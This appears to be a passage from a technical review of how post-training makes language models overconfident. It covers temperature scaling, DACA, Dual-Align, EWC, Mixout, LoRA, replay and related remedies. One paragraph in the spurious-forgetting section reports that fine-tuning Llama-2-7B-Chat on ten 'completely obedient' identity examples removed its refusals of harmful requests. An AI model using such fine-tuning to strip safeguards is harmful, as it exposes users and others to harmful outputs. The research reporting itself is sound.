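| Collapsed | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.245 |
| Collapsed, then rescaled | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.1875 |

A temperature of 2.5 undoes the sharpening completely. The best temperature for the collapsed model gives a confidence of 0.75 everywhere. Its ECE is also zero, but the difference between the groups is gone, and the Brier score falls no lower than 0.1875. A low ECE after rescaling is therefore weak evidence that the information survived, and the Brier score and AUROC are better measures.

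Temperature scaling can also fail when calibration is still recoverable. If post-training had moved the two groups to 0.99 and 0.98, the best single temperature would give 0.78 and 0.74, still badly calibrated. But the groups would still be in the right order, and a lookup table that mapped 0.99 to 0.90 and 0.98 to 0.60 would fully restore calibration.

Rescaling corrects only the model's outputs. So does refitting the threshold of a conformal method, which returns a set of answers instead of a confidence. Merging with the base model is a different kind of repair because it changes the weights.

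### One temperature for every answer

An early rescaling test looks like the sharpened case. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) mainly studied Anthropic's base models, but they also tested an assistant trained from those models by RLHF. The assistant was badly miscalibrated, and dividing its logits by a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three different evaluations. We would expect this if human ratings had simply rewarded likely text, because such a reward raises the base model's probabilities to a power.

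This was a quick experiment on a 2022 model, and its only evidence is calibration curves, which don't show how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues also warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort confidence in ways that no temperature setting could correct.

Fitting a temperature normally requires questions with known answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the base model instead. Its method, DACA, runs the base and post-trained models on unlabelled questions and chooses the temperature for the post-trained model that minimizes the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities.

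DACA fits the temperature using only the questions on which the two models choose the same answer, because a few disagreements would make the post-trained model underconfident on the other questions. Suppose there are two options, the base model gives A 60%, and the post-trained model chooses B. Matching the base model would require a confidence of 40% in B, but changing the temperature never changes which answer leads, so B stays above 50%. The fit therefore pushes the temperature towards infinity, which brings the confidence in B towards 50%. The base model's 60% is also the wrong target for the confidence in B, since it estimates the chance that A is right.

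Their most useful test for understanding why calibration is lost covers three versions of Llama-3.1-8B that the research institute Ai2 released after successive stages of post-training. The questions came from MedMCQA, a dataset of medical exam questions.

| Stages completed | ECE before rescaling | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.237 | 0.213 |
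| SFT and DPO | 0.251 | 0.054 | 0.282 | 0.212 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 0.252 | 0.060 | 0.282 | 0.212 |

DPO added ten points of ECE and worsened the Brier score by 0.045. After rescaling, the Brier score was within 0.001 of the SFT model's. Unless a change in accuracy hid a loss, DPO and RLVR stretched the scale of confidence and left the information about which answers are doubtful largely intact. The rescaling uses one number, fitted without labels, which cannot carry information about individual questions, so that information must come from the post-trained model's own logits.

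This fits the objective explanation better than a random disturbance of the weights, which would probably scramble the order of the answers too. However, the comparison starts after SFT, so it cannot rule out a loss of calibration during SFT.

On MMLU, DACA did about as well as a temperature fitted with labels. It reduced ECE from 0.237 to 0.086 for the post-trained Gemma-3-12B and from 0.129 to 0.078 for Llama-3-70B, while the labelled fit reached 0.097 and 0.084. The labelled method was at a disadvantage because Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, with few labelled questions in each. Part of the remaining error is noise, since ECE on a small set of answers is above zero even for a calibrated model.

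The reference model doesn't have to be the post-trained model's own base model. Luo and colleagues calibrated OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose base model is not public, using three small base models from other companies. ECE on MedMCQA fell from 0.212 to between 0.070 and 0.080, and the Brier score fell from 0.216 to about 0.150. A small Gemma model has no record of the confidence of GPT-4o's base model, but it can substitute for labels because it indicates roughly how hard the questions are. DACA's success is therefore evidence that the post-trained model still ranks its answers usefully, and it doesn't depend on restoring the model's earlier state.

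### Where the two models part

Two models can reach the same answer through different internal computations, so matching their final probabilities might hide a deeper change. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* by comparing the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They applied each model's final readout to its intermediate layers, which gives a provisional probability for each answer letter at every layer, and measured how far the two versions differed.

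When the models agreed on the answer, their provisional probabilities stayed close across the layers, and the main difference was higher final confidence after post-training. This again looks like sharpening. When they disagreed, the probabilities were close in the early layers and then split sharply at one intermediate layer. That split is less informative than it seems, because two models that end with different answers must diverge at some layer.

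The Dual-Align method adds a second target for questions where the post-trained and base models diverge. It measures how evenly the post-trained model's support for its answer is spread over the layers after the divergence, and chooses a temperature that makes this spread resemble the base model's. The result is still a single temperature for all questions, so it cannot repair the divergent processing. Raising the temperature also makes the spread more even by construction, so a match with the base model does not show that the post-trained model has returned to its earlier reasoning.

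| Post-trained model, on MMLU | ECE before | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

The last column, which is the most relevant to what survives, shows that a single temperature removes between 78% and 86% of the calibration error in all three models. DACA's weaker result for Gemma therefore comes from a poor choice of temperature, since better ones were available.

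### Temperatures that depend on the text

A temperature fitted on one kind of text can fail on another. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) fitted temperatures on general instructions and responses, then tested the models on exams and factual questions. For Llama-2-7b-Chat on MMLU, a single temperature reduced ECE only from 0.298 to 0.270. Most tokens in ordinary prose don't answer a question, so the best temperature for the prose may not suit the few tokens that do.

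Their own method trains a small add-on that takes the model's last hidden state, the internal representation just before the readout, and predicts a separate temperature for every token. The add-on reduced ECE on MMLU to 0.125, on TriviaQA from 0.221 to 0.069, and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, from 0.507 to 0.197. It was not trained on any of these tests. The hidden state evidently contains some information about where the model is overconfident.

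Much of the gain comes from the training loss, though. The loss rewards confidence when the model's top token is right, as cross-entropy does, but pulls the probabilities towards a uniform distribution over the vocabulary when it is wrong. With plain cross-entropy, the add-on only reached an ECE of 0.226 on MMLU. Increasing the weight on the uniform term kept lowering MMLU ECE, from 0.197 at a weight of 0.1 to 0.113 at 0.6, partly because it lowers confidence on all answers.

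The Brier score helps to separate the two effects. Llama-2-7b-Chat gets 47.4% of MMLU right, so giving every answer a confidence of 47.4% would produce a Brier score of 0.249. The adaptive method reached 0.227, so its confidence still distinguishes better answers from worse ones. On TruthfulQA, it scored 0.264, worse than the 0.218 that a constant confidence would produce, despite the large fall in ECE. For the larger Llama-2-13b-Chat on TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.061 while the Brier score stayed at 0.200. A single temperature gave nearly the same ECE, 0.065, with a better Brier score of 0.185, so the adaptive temperatures had apparently made confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

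### Calibration after further fine-tuning

Developers can also train the overconfident model further. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each of four preference-trained models on the correct answer letters for 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA, using ordinary cross-entropy. They then tested the models on 2,000 other questions from the same exams and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions not used in the training.

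| Model | ECE at the start, same exams / ARC | With one temperature | After fine-tuning | Accuracy on the same exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.024 / 0.069 | 62.3% to 64.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 / 0.085 | 0.060 / 0.022 | 0.038 / 0.033 | 43.4% to 44.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.054 / 0.023 | 62.1% to 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.065 / 0.042 | 63.3% to 65.1% |

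Fine-tuning beat the single temperature on the exams it was trained on, and on ARC for two of the four models. It did not harm what preference training had taught. In AlpacaEval, where another model judges replies against those of a strong assistant, the Tülu model's win rate went from 21.4% to 22.6%, and the other three models changed little. A model can therefore be a good assistant without being overconfident about exams. Xiao and colleagues suggest that preference training teaches a model to put nearly all its probability on one of two replies, and that this carries over to answer letters, which would make the overconfidence on exams a side effect of the objective.

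The experiment doesn't show that the model recovered its earlier confidence estimates. The model received 3,000 correct answers, so it could have learned from them how often it is right and lowered its confidence to match, even if the earlier estimates had been lost. ECE can't distinguish recovery from new learning, for the same reason as in the collapsed example.

Xiao and colleagues also propose a limit on what such repairs can achieve. Their threshold is the highest accuracy a perfectly calibrated model can reach. Below it, in the "calibratable" regime, a model can become calibrated without losing accuracy. Above it, in the "non-calibratable" regime, some calibration error is unavoidable and can grow with the distance from the threshold. They place most preference-trained models below the threshold, which agrees with the table.

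To illustrate the other regime, they trained the models to predict the text of the questions as well as the answers. The Tülu model's accuracy on the same exams rose to 83.4%, and its ECE was 0.090 even with an added penalty on calibration error. Its accuracy on ARC was 79.9%, no higher than after the simpler fine-tuning, so the extra gain was largely specific to those exams.

A strict limit of this kind is hard to accept for ordinary ECE, because a model that is right 83% of the time could reach an ECE of zero by giving every answer a confidence of 83%. The trade-off more plausibly describes training, where fitting a small set of questions very closely raises accuracy but also makes the model overconfident.

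### Knowledge that changes item by item

A model's confidence from before post-training would be of little use if post-training had replaced most of what the model knew. The table uses item-level counts from Harmon and colleagues' study to show the share of all questions that Llama-3.1-8B stopped or started answering correctly after instruction tuning, corrected for guessing.

| Category | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after |
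|---|---|---|
| Culture | 25.3% | 3.9% |
| Knowledge | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| Liberal arts | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| Science and technology | 5.9% | 15.1% |
| Mathematics | 7.3% | 19.3% |
| All categories | 10.8% | 11.4% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the model lost about a fifth of the answers it had previously gotten right other than by chance. The larger Qwen2.5 models lost less, with the 32-billion-parameter model losing 6.7%.

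The correction estimates the losses expected from guessing alone. If a model's accuracy before training is a and each question has k options, lucky guesses should account for (1 − a) ÷ (k − 1) of all questions. Multiplying this share by the error rate after training gives the expected losses. With four options per question, a model that is right 60% of the time before and after training would appear to lose (0.4 ÷ 3) × 0.4, or 5.3%, of the questions without forgetting anything.

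The correction assumes that a model either answers a question consistently or picks uniformly at random among the options, so it misses cases where the model's probability is split between two options and it samples a different one each time. A comparison of INTELLECT-2 with its predecessor suggests that this noise is small in strong models. Further training seems to have changed the 32-billion-parameter model very little, and it lost 1.3% and gained 1.4%.

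The category names make the loss of facts seem larger than it is. "Culture" consists of two tests, one on the plausibility of sentences about sports and one on film recommendations, and "knowledge" includes counting objects and understanding short stories. In the liberal arts category, which covers law, history and similar subjects, gains exceeded losses.

Some of the losses also come from the way the models reply. Harmon and colleagues found coding models that put the answer inside a Python program, and others that answered with a number when the options were numbers and the prompt asked for a letter. A specialised coding model seemed to have forgotten a great deal when they tested it in a chat format, but much less when the prompt included worked examples. They caution that a loss by their measure may be a failure to elicit knowledge the model still has.

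Because of the turnover, the base model's confidence is out of date for a substantial minority of questions. The post-trained model should be less confident on questions it can no longer answer and more confident on those it has learned to answer. An anchor that held every probability at its old value would preserve some confidence that no longer fits the answers. DACA's restriction to questions on which the two models agree is one response to this problem.

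### Truthfulness directions and entropy neurons

Much of the internal processing that a model uses to judge whether a statement is true stays in the same layers and token positions after post-training. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base, SFT and fully post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They gave the models pairs of simple statements, one true and one false, such as claims about which country a city is in. They copied hidden states from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one, one layer and token at a time, and recorded where this moved the model's judgement towards "true".

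The places that mattered were nearly the same before and after post-training. For the Llama models, the maps of these places in the base and post-trained models had a correlation of at least 0.98 on every dataset, for both the SFT version and the final version. Hidden states from the base model usually still worked when Du and colleagues inserted them into the post-trained model. Inserting the post-trained model's hidden states into the base model often failed, which suggests that post-training kept the old representations and added new ones.

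They also computed a "truthfulness direction" for each model, the difference between its average hidden state on true statements and its average on false ones, and used it to classify new statements. On the post-trained Llama, a classifier built from the base model's direction was between 2.3 percentage points less accurate and 3.8 points more accurate than one built from the post-trained model's own direction. On statements about cities, for example, the base model's classifier was 95.9% accurate and the post-trained model's was 94.7% accurate. Adding the base model's direction to the post-trained model's hidden states also changed its true-or-false answers about as effectively as adding its own.

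This result carries more weight because the same technique did detect a change in the model's internal direction for refusing requests. Adding the post-trained Llama's own refusal direction made it refuse all harmless requests, while adding the base model's made it refuse only 8%.

A model could keep its truthfulness direction and still lose calibration. The researchers supplied short, unambiguous statements, whereas calibration concerns how likely the model's own answer is to be right, often on questions where it is uncertain. The classifier's accuracy also depends on ranking and thresholds, so a model could keep it while reporting 99% confidence in every answer. The result does count against the idea that models become overconfident because they can no longer distinguish true statements from false ones.

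A more direct candidate is a small group of "entropy neurons" in the last layers, which have large weights but little effect on which token ranks first. They act through the normalisation step before the readout, scaling all the logits up or down much as a temperature does. If post-training had removed or rewired these neurons, that would explain why adjusting a single temperature restores so much of the calibration.

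Du and colleagues identified entropy neurons by taking the quarter of neurons in the last layer with the largest weights and selecting the ten with the least direct effect on the choice of token. Most of the selected neurons were the same in the base and post-trained models, and these shared neurons had similar weights. They conclude that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence. However, they compared only which neurons were selected and their weights, and a neuron with unchanged weights can still fire more or less strongly if earlier layers send it different inputs. Ruling that out would require measuring the activations, or copying them from the base model into the post-trained model and checking whether confidence falls.

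### Reading correctness from hidden states

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states, here to predict whether the model's answer is right. If a probe succeeds on an overconfident model, the hidden states contain information that the output probabilities don't reflect. The adaptive temperature method provides this kind of evidence because its add-on uses a frozen model's hidden states. Its simplest version, a linear function of the last hidden state, reached an ECE of 0.140 on MMLU, compared with 0.125 for the full version, which adds a transformer layer. A linear function must therefore capture most of the information the full version uses.

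A probe may learn a connection from its labels that the model never uses. For example, a hidden state might record that a question is about an obscure treaty. A probe trained on labels can learn that the model usually gets such questions wrong, even if nothing in the model connects obscurity with doubt. The probe's success shows that the information is present. To show that the model relies on it, researchers would have to change the relevant part of the hidden state and see the output change, as Du and colleagues did with the truthfulness direction.

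Whether the model stays frozen also affects what a test can show. Kadavath and colleagues added a new output to a 52-billion-parameter base model to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. They made the training labels by sampling 30 answers to each TriviaQA question. The output predicted correctness well on new trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.864. But they fine-tuned the entire model along with the output, so the result shows what the model could learn rather than what it already represented.

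They also tested the new output on other tasks after training it only on trivia. Its AUROC was 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.687 on writing Python functions and 0.606 on predicting the last word of a passage. Its calibration on these tasks was often poor, mostly because it was underconfident. Post-training could not have caused this, because the model was a base model. A learned estimate of correctness can therefore keep some of its ability to rank answers on new material while its probabilities become miscalibrated. So if a probe lost its calibration when researchers moved it from a base model to an assistant, that would not prove that the assistant had lost anything.

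### Information that models do not state

Asking an overconfident model how confident it is might recover any useful estimates it still has. Luo and colleagues tested this as a baseline for DACA. On MMLU, the stated confidence of the post-trained Gemma-3-12B had an ECE of 0.255, compared with 0.237 for its raw token probabilities and 0.086 after rescaling them. For Llama-3-70B, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.112, slightly better than the 0.129 of the raw probabilities but worse than the rescaled ones. Combining the confidence stated in reply to several different prompts did not consistently help.

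Damani and colleagues' runs on HotpotQA showed a similar gap between token probabilities and stated confidence. Poor stated confidence is therefore weak evidence of erasure, especially since base models are also bad at stating their confidence.

### Spurious forgetting

A model can also stop showing an ordinary skill while keeping most of what supports it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, call this spurious forgetting. They argue that performance depends both on knowledge and on what they call task alignment, the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular kind of request.

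To separate the two, they invented 200,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They trained a new language model on statements about 100,000 of these people, and then on questions and answers about the same people. This second stage taught it how to answer questions but added no new facts. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 people who weren't in the earlier training data. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

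Next they took copies of the model saved at various points, retrained each for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies saved during the first 150 steps of the new task, and to about 96% for the copy saved at the end. Learning one invented person's birthday cannot reveal another's, so the model must have retained the facts it recovered. The remaining four points may be a real loss.

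The weight changes are consistent with this. The first 150 training steps on the new task moved the weights in nearly the same space of directions as learning the old questions had, but raised the loss on those questions. Later steps moved the weights in largely different directions. Zheng and colleagues interpret the early steps as undoing the model's way of answering, with little effect on its knowledge of the facts.

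They found an even more abrupt case in a released assistant, Llama-2-7B-Chat. Training it on ten examples that gave it a new, completely obedient identity cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to zero. Training it on ten examples of refusals then restored the rate to about 99%. This test is less strict than the one with invented people, because even a model that had lost its earlier training could learn a general rule to refuse from ten examples.

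Calibration faces the same difficulty, because "be less confident" is also a general rule that a model can learn from a few thousand labelled questions and apply to new ones. The recovery in Xiao and colleagues' experiment resembles the return of the refusals more than the return of the birthdays. A test as strict as the one with invented people would have to go beyond measuring ECE on held-out questions and show that brief retraining restores the model's distinction between doubtful and safe answers, on questions whose difficulty the retraining data could not reveal.

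Changing the prompt is the other common way to expose spurious forgetting, and it has had mixed results for calibration. Removing the chat template restored little of the lost calibration in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, but it reversed at least half of the increase in confident errors in free-text answers.

The comparison of the three Llama stages comes closest to passing a strict test, because it used no labels and compared Brier scores, which would have shown a collapse. By that standard, the calibration lost during DPO was recoverable, and RLVR caused almost no further loss. To cover all of post-training, the comparison would also need the base model's Brier score on the questions where all the versions give the same answer. That score would show whether SFT had already erased something that temperature scaling cannot restore.

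## Trials of weight constraints and replay in one round of fine-tuning

Rescaling and retraining repair a model that is already overconfident. Developers can also try to prevent the loss of calibration during fine-tuning by keeping the weights close to their pretrained values or by replaying pretraining text. All the trials below use cross-entropy fine-tuning, so the main alternative explanation to forgetting is that the model overfits to the example answers.

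### Penalties on moving the weights

The simplest constraint adds a quadratic penalty to the loss on the new task:

loss(w) + (λ/2) × Σ (wᵢ − w⁰ᵢ)²

Here w⁰ᵢ is the pretrained value of weight i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary weight decay has the same form but pulls every weight towards zero.

An equal penalty on all weights ignores the fact that some matter much more than others. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, therefore proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which multiplies each term by an importance Fᵢ:

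loss(w) + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − w⁰ᵢ)²

Fᵢ = average over old examples of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂wᵢ)²

Fᵢ is the diagonal entry of a matrix called the Fisher information. It is large when a small change in the weight has a large effect on the probability of the old answers. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) describes it as the sensitivity of the model's likelihood to that weight. A small sample can be enough to estimate it, as in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), where 200 images gave a stable estimate on a standard image dataset.

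The formula comes from Bayes' rule. The probability of a set of weights given the data from both tasks is proportional to the likelihood of the new data times the probability of those weights given the old data. The second factor contains everything the network learned from the old task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it by a bell curve centred on the old weights, narrower for weights with a larger Fᵢ. The negative logarithm of this curve is the quadratic penalty.

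Suppose a network has two weights, both zero after the old task, with F equal to 1 for the first and 1/8 for the second. The new task's loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)², which is lowest when the weights add up to 1. With λ = 1, EWC moves the first weight to 0.1 and the second to 0.8, so their sum reaches 90% of the target, and the loss on the old task rises by about 0.045. An equal penalty on both weights that allowed the same sum would move each to 0.45 and raise the old loss by 0.114.

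Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same contrast when they trained a network on handwritten digits and then on the same digits with the pixels shuffled. An equal penalty on every weight limited forgetting of the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network learned the second task and retained the first, and the method also worked over longer sequences of tasks.

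In principle, EWC should protect confidence as well as accuracy. For small weight changes, ½ Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − w⁰ᵢ)² approximates the KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs on the old data, provided that the answers y in the formula for Fᵢ come from the model's own predictions and that interactions between weights are negligible. EWC would therefore penalize a change that raised a probability from 70% to 95%, even if the leading answer stayed the same. But computing Fᵢ requires examples of the old task, which for a language model means a sample of pretraining text or a substitute. The calibration trials described here used the equal penalty, which needs no old data.

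### Mixout and LoRA

Lee, Cho and Kang (2019) proposed *Mixout*, a random version of the weight constraint. At each training step, it picks neurons with probability p and temporarily replaces their outgoing weights with the pretrained ones. For losses that curve upwards everywhere, they prove that this acts at least as strongly as a quadratic penalty whose strength is proportional to p/(1 − p), which is 1 at p = 0.5 and 9 at p = 0.9. Neural networks don't have such losses, so the proof is only a guide. In a small digit-recognition experiment, fine-tuning on a second dataset with Mixout still reduced accuracy on the original one from 99.2% to about 72%. Accuracy fell further with ordinary dropout, which uses zeros in place of the pretrained weights.

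Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to some of the weight matrices. In *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Steele (2026) writes the addition as (α/r) × BA, where B has r columns, A has r rows and α is a scaling constant. For a 768 × 768 matrix with r = 8, LoRA trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. The low rank restricts the kinds of change fine-tuning can make to the weights, but the loss does not penalise large changes of the kinds it allows.

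### RoBERTa on masked words and three new tasks

*Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, which attributes the overconfidence of fine-tuned models to catastrophic forgetting, also tests a wide range of remedies. He and colleagues used RoBERTa-base, a small model from 2019 pretrained to fill in hidden words, and first measured its calibration on that task. With 15% of the words hidden, its ECE was between 2.7% and 7.5% on text from seven datasets (7.5% is 0.075 on the scale used for the other studies). With half hidden, its ECE was between 4.3% and 10.1%.

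He and colleagues then put a new classification layer on the model and fine-tuned it separately for three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI); judging whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing (QQP); and choosing the most plausible continuation of a description (SWAG). They tested each model on new examples from the same dataset and on a related dataset from a different source. For the Quora model, the related dataset was TwitterPPDB, a set of pairs of tweets that share a link.

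They compared full fine-tuning with five methods that constrain the weights: LoRA, Mixout, the equal penalty, adapters and prefix tuning. Adapters are small trainable modules inserted into a frozen model, and prefix tuning adds trainable vectors to the inputs of its attention layers.

Their own method, joint training, continues the hidden-word task during fine-tuning. In one version the hidden words come from the new task's own text. In another they come from WikiText-103, a part of the pretraining text, and the model learns to match the pretrained model's probabilities for each word instead of the actual word. This second version combines replay with a KL anchor:

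α × KL(pretrained ‖ current) on hidden words + cross-entropy on the new labels + β × size of the internal representation

The table gives ECE in per cent, first on the dataset used for training and then on the related one. The figures are averages over five runs, except in the last two rows, which He et al. copied from other papers. Mixup trains on blends of two examples, and the Bayesian method treats the model's attention weights as random.

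| Method | SNLI / MNLI | QQP / TwitterPPDB | SWAG / HellaSWAG | Accuracy on QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2.21 / 4.06 | 2.44 / 10.09 | 1.38 / 8.80 | 91.3% |
| Adapters | 1.32 / 1.98 | 1.37 / 9.84 | 3.25 / 11.13 | 90.2% |
| LoRA | 1.28 / 1.70 | 1.05 / 8.55 | 5.12 / 4.38 | 88.5% |
| Prefix tuning | 1.68 / 1.53 | 1.46 / 8.02 | 4.20 / 5.76 | 87.7% |
| Weight decay towards pretrained weights | 1.71 / 0.87 | 1.25 / 8.01 | 1.29 / 8.21 | 90.0% |
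| Mixout | 1.70 / 1.14 | 1.17 / 5.75 | 0.78 / 7.52 | 89.8% |
| Joint training, task text | 0.67 / 1.26 | 0.57 / 6.49 | 0.91 / 7.64 | 90.4% |
| Joint training, pretraining text, distilled | 1.09 / 1.20 | 0.91 / 1.27 | 1.94 / 5.23 | 90.5% |
| The same with label smoothing | 1.48 / 1.90 | 0.77 / 2.21 | 1.20 / 1.62 | 90.4% |
| Mixup | 1.28 / 1.37 | 2.18 / 3.96 | 1.12 / 1.86 | 89.8% |
| Bayesian attention | 2.62 / 2.67 | 1.74 / 9.42 | 1.32 / 9.72 | 91.7% |

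On TwitterPPDB, where full fine-tuning was worst calibrated, ECE fell from 10.09 to 8.55 with LoRA, 8.01 with weight decay towards the pretrained weights, 5.75 with Mixout and 1.27 with distilled joint training on pretraining text, an 87% reduction. The weight constraints had to be strong to achieve their reductions. Mixout worked best at p = 0.9 on all three tasks, and on TwitterPPDB it lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 83.7%. Joint training lowered accuracy by less than one point on QQP and slightly raised it on TwitterPPDB. Judged by whether a remedy spares the new task, the joint training result is good evidence for the forgetting explanation.

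Most of the improvement came from replay. When the model was trained to predict the actual hidden words of the pretraining text, without distillation, ECE on TwitterPPDB was 2.86. Distillation lowered it to 1.27 and lowered ECE on HellaSWAG from 7.64 to 5.23, but made no difference on MNLI. The choice of text mattered more than distillation, since ECE on TwitterPPDB stayed above 6 with or without distillation when the new task's own text was used instead.

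The comparison somewhat favours joint training, however. He and colleagues tuned it using validation data from both the original and the related dataset, but chose the learning rates for LoRA, adapters and prefix tuning by accuracy on the original dataset alone. Joint training also includes the penalty on the size of the internal representation, which they describe as similar in effect to temperature scaling. This penalty probably explains little of the 1.27 result, because it was fairly weak in that run, with β at 10⁻⁷ in a search range from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁴.

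### Calibrated on one task, overconfident on another

He et al. found that RoBERTa was well calibrated when predicting hidden words before fine-tuning, and poorly calibrated when identifying paraphrases after it. But RoBERTa had no calibration on paraphrases to lose, because the classification layer was new and the model had never given probabilities for that task. A direct test of forgetting would put the original word-prediction layer back on the fine-tuned model and measure ECE on hidden words again, but the paper reports that measure only for the pretrained model. The pretrained model's ECE on hidden words was highest on TwitterPPDB, at 7.52. The ECE of 1.27 that joint training reached on paraphrases can't be a preserved value of the same quantity.

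This objection does not rule out a weaker version of the forgetting explanation, in which pretraining might give a model internal features that help it recognise unfamiliar text, and fine-tuning might erase them. He and colleagues have some evidence for this. As the Quora model trained, its average confidence on WikiText passages, which contain no question pairs, rose to nearly 100%, higher than on real pairs. Mixout and joint training on pretraining text greatly reduced this overconfidence, while LoRA and the equal weight penalty reduced it only slightly. The jointly trained model was also less confident on book passages it had not seen in fine-tuning, so the reduction was not limited to WikiText.

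But a model can be overconfident on unfamiliar text without having forgotten anything. After full fine-tuning, the Quora model was fairly well calibrated on new Quora questions, with an ECE of 2.44, but it was overconfident on tweets, where training with a proper loss on Quora questions does not ensure calibration. A classifier trained from scratch can have the same problem, and He and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuned language models were better calibrated than models without pretraining.

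The Mixup results support the same conclusion. Mixup does nothing to preserve pretrained features, yet its ECE was lower than that of any weight constraint on TwitterPPDB (3.96) and lower than that of distilled joint training on HellaSWAG (1.86). Mixup blends the labels of training examples as well as their inputs, so the model no longer trains towards complete certainty. Label smoothing also changes the labels, and adding it to joint training reduced ECE on HellaSWAG from 5.23 to 1.62, though it slightly worsened the other two out-of-domain results. The comparisons with Mixup are inexact because its runs used slightly different training settings.

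Preserving the pretrained weights doesn't reliably preserve calibration either. LoRA leaves them unchanged, yet it raised ECE on SWAG from 1.38 to 5.12, and adapters and prefix tuning also raised it. On HellaSWAG, LoRA halved ECE. This may be because LoRA made the model less confident on both datasets, which would help where full fine-tuning had made it overconfident and hurt where its confidence had been about right. The table can't confirm this, because ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

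The trial is stronger evidence that replay reduces the loss of calibration than that forgetting causes it. Replay might restore lost features, but it might also work as extra training on varied text that keeps the model from overfitting to a narrow task.

### Overconfidence from familiar data

If forgetting causes overconfidence, examples that a model already answers correctly should do little harm, because training on them should change it little. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*. They sorted training questions by asking an assistant version of Llama-3-8B each one with ten different prompts. A question counted as known if the model's most likely answer was right every time, and as unknown if the model was never right, even when they sampled its answers at random. They then fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of school science questions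 from the OpenBookQA dataset, varying the proportions of known and unknown questions.

Calibration got worse as the share of known questions in the training data rose, both on new questions from the same set and on two other exams. When the model was trained only on known questions, its accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps while its confidence kept rising, whereas accuracy and confidence rose together when it was trained only on unknown questions. Training on unknown questions also made the model better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.85 after 600 steps, compared with 0.77 for training on known questions. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern with other datasets, with three other models, and with full fine-tuning as well as LoRA.

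The selection of questions may explain part of the effect. The earlier model is 70% confident and 70% accurate on questions it can't tell apart. If we train it only on the questions it gets right, cross-entropy is lowest at 100% confidence, because its leading answer is correct in every example. Training it only on those it gets wrong lowers its confidence in its leading answer. Both samples misrepresent the questions it will face later. Purely unknown data gave the best calibration, although this reasoning predicts underconfidence. Such data may have offset overconfidence that the assistant already had or that fine-tuning creates anyway.

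The selection argument also implies that removing known questions from an ordinary dataset won't always improve calibration. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of them, it improved on ARC-Challenge but got worse on OpenBookQA.

They propose a different remedy, CogCalib, which changes the loss according to how well the model already predicts each example. If the example's loss is below a threshold, CogCalib adds a term that discourages high confidence, such as label smoothing. Otherwise it uses the cross-entropy loss alone. It updates the threshold during training, using a separate set of questions to find which loss values best distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

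| Llama-3-8B, tested on | ECE after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning | With one temperature | CogCalib with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 11.2% | 9.9% | 2.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 16.5% | 12.3% | 4.8% |
| Psychology questions from MMLU | 23.4% | 21.3% | 14.8% |

In the first two rows, Wang and colleagues tested the model on the exam they had trained it on. In the third, they had trained it on OpenBookQA. Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly in all three. CogCalib improved calibration without using old data or keeping the weights close to their earlier values, so the improvement did not require a remedy for forgetting. As in the multilingual experiments with label smoothing, softer targets can lower confidence regardless of what raised it, and the remaining error on psychology questions may have other causes.

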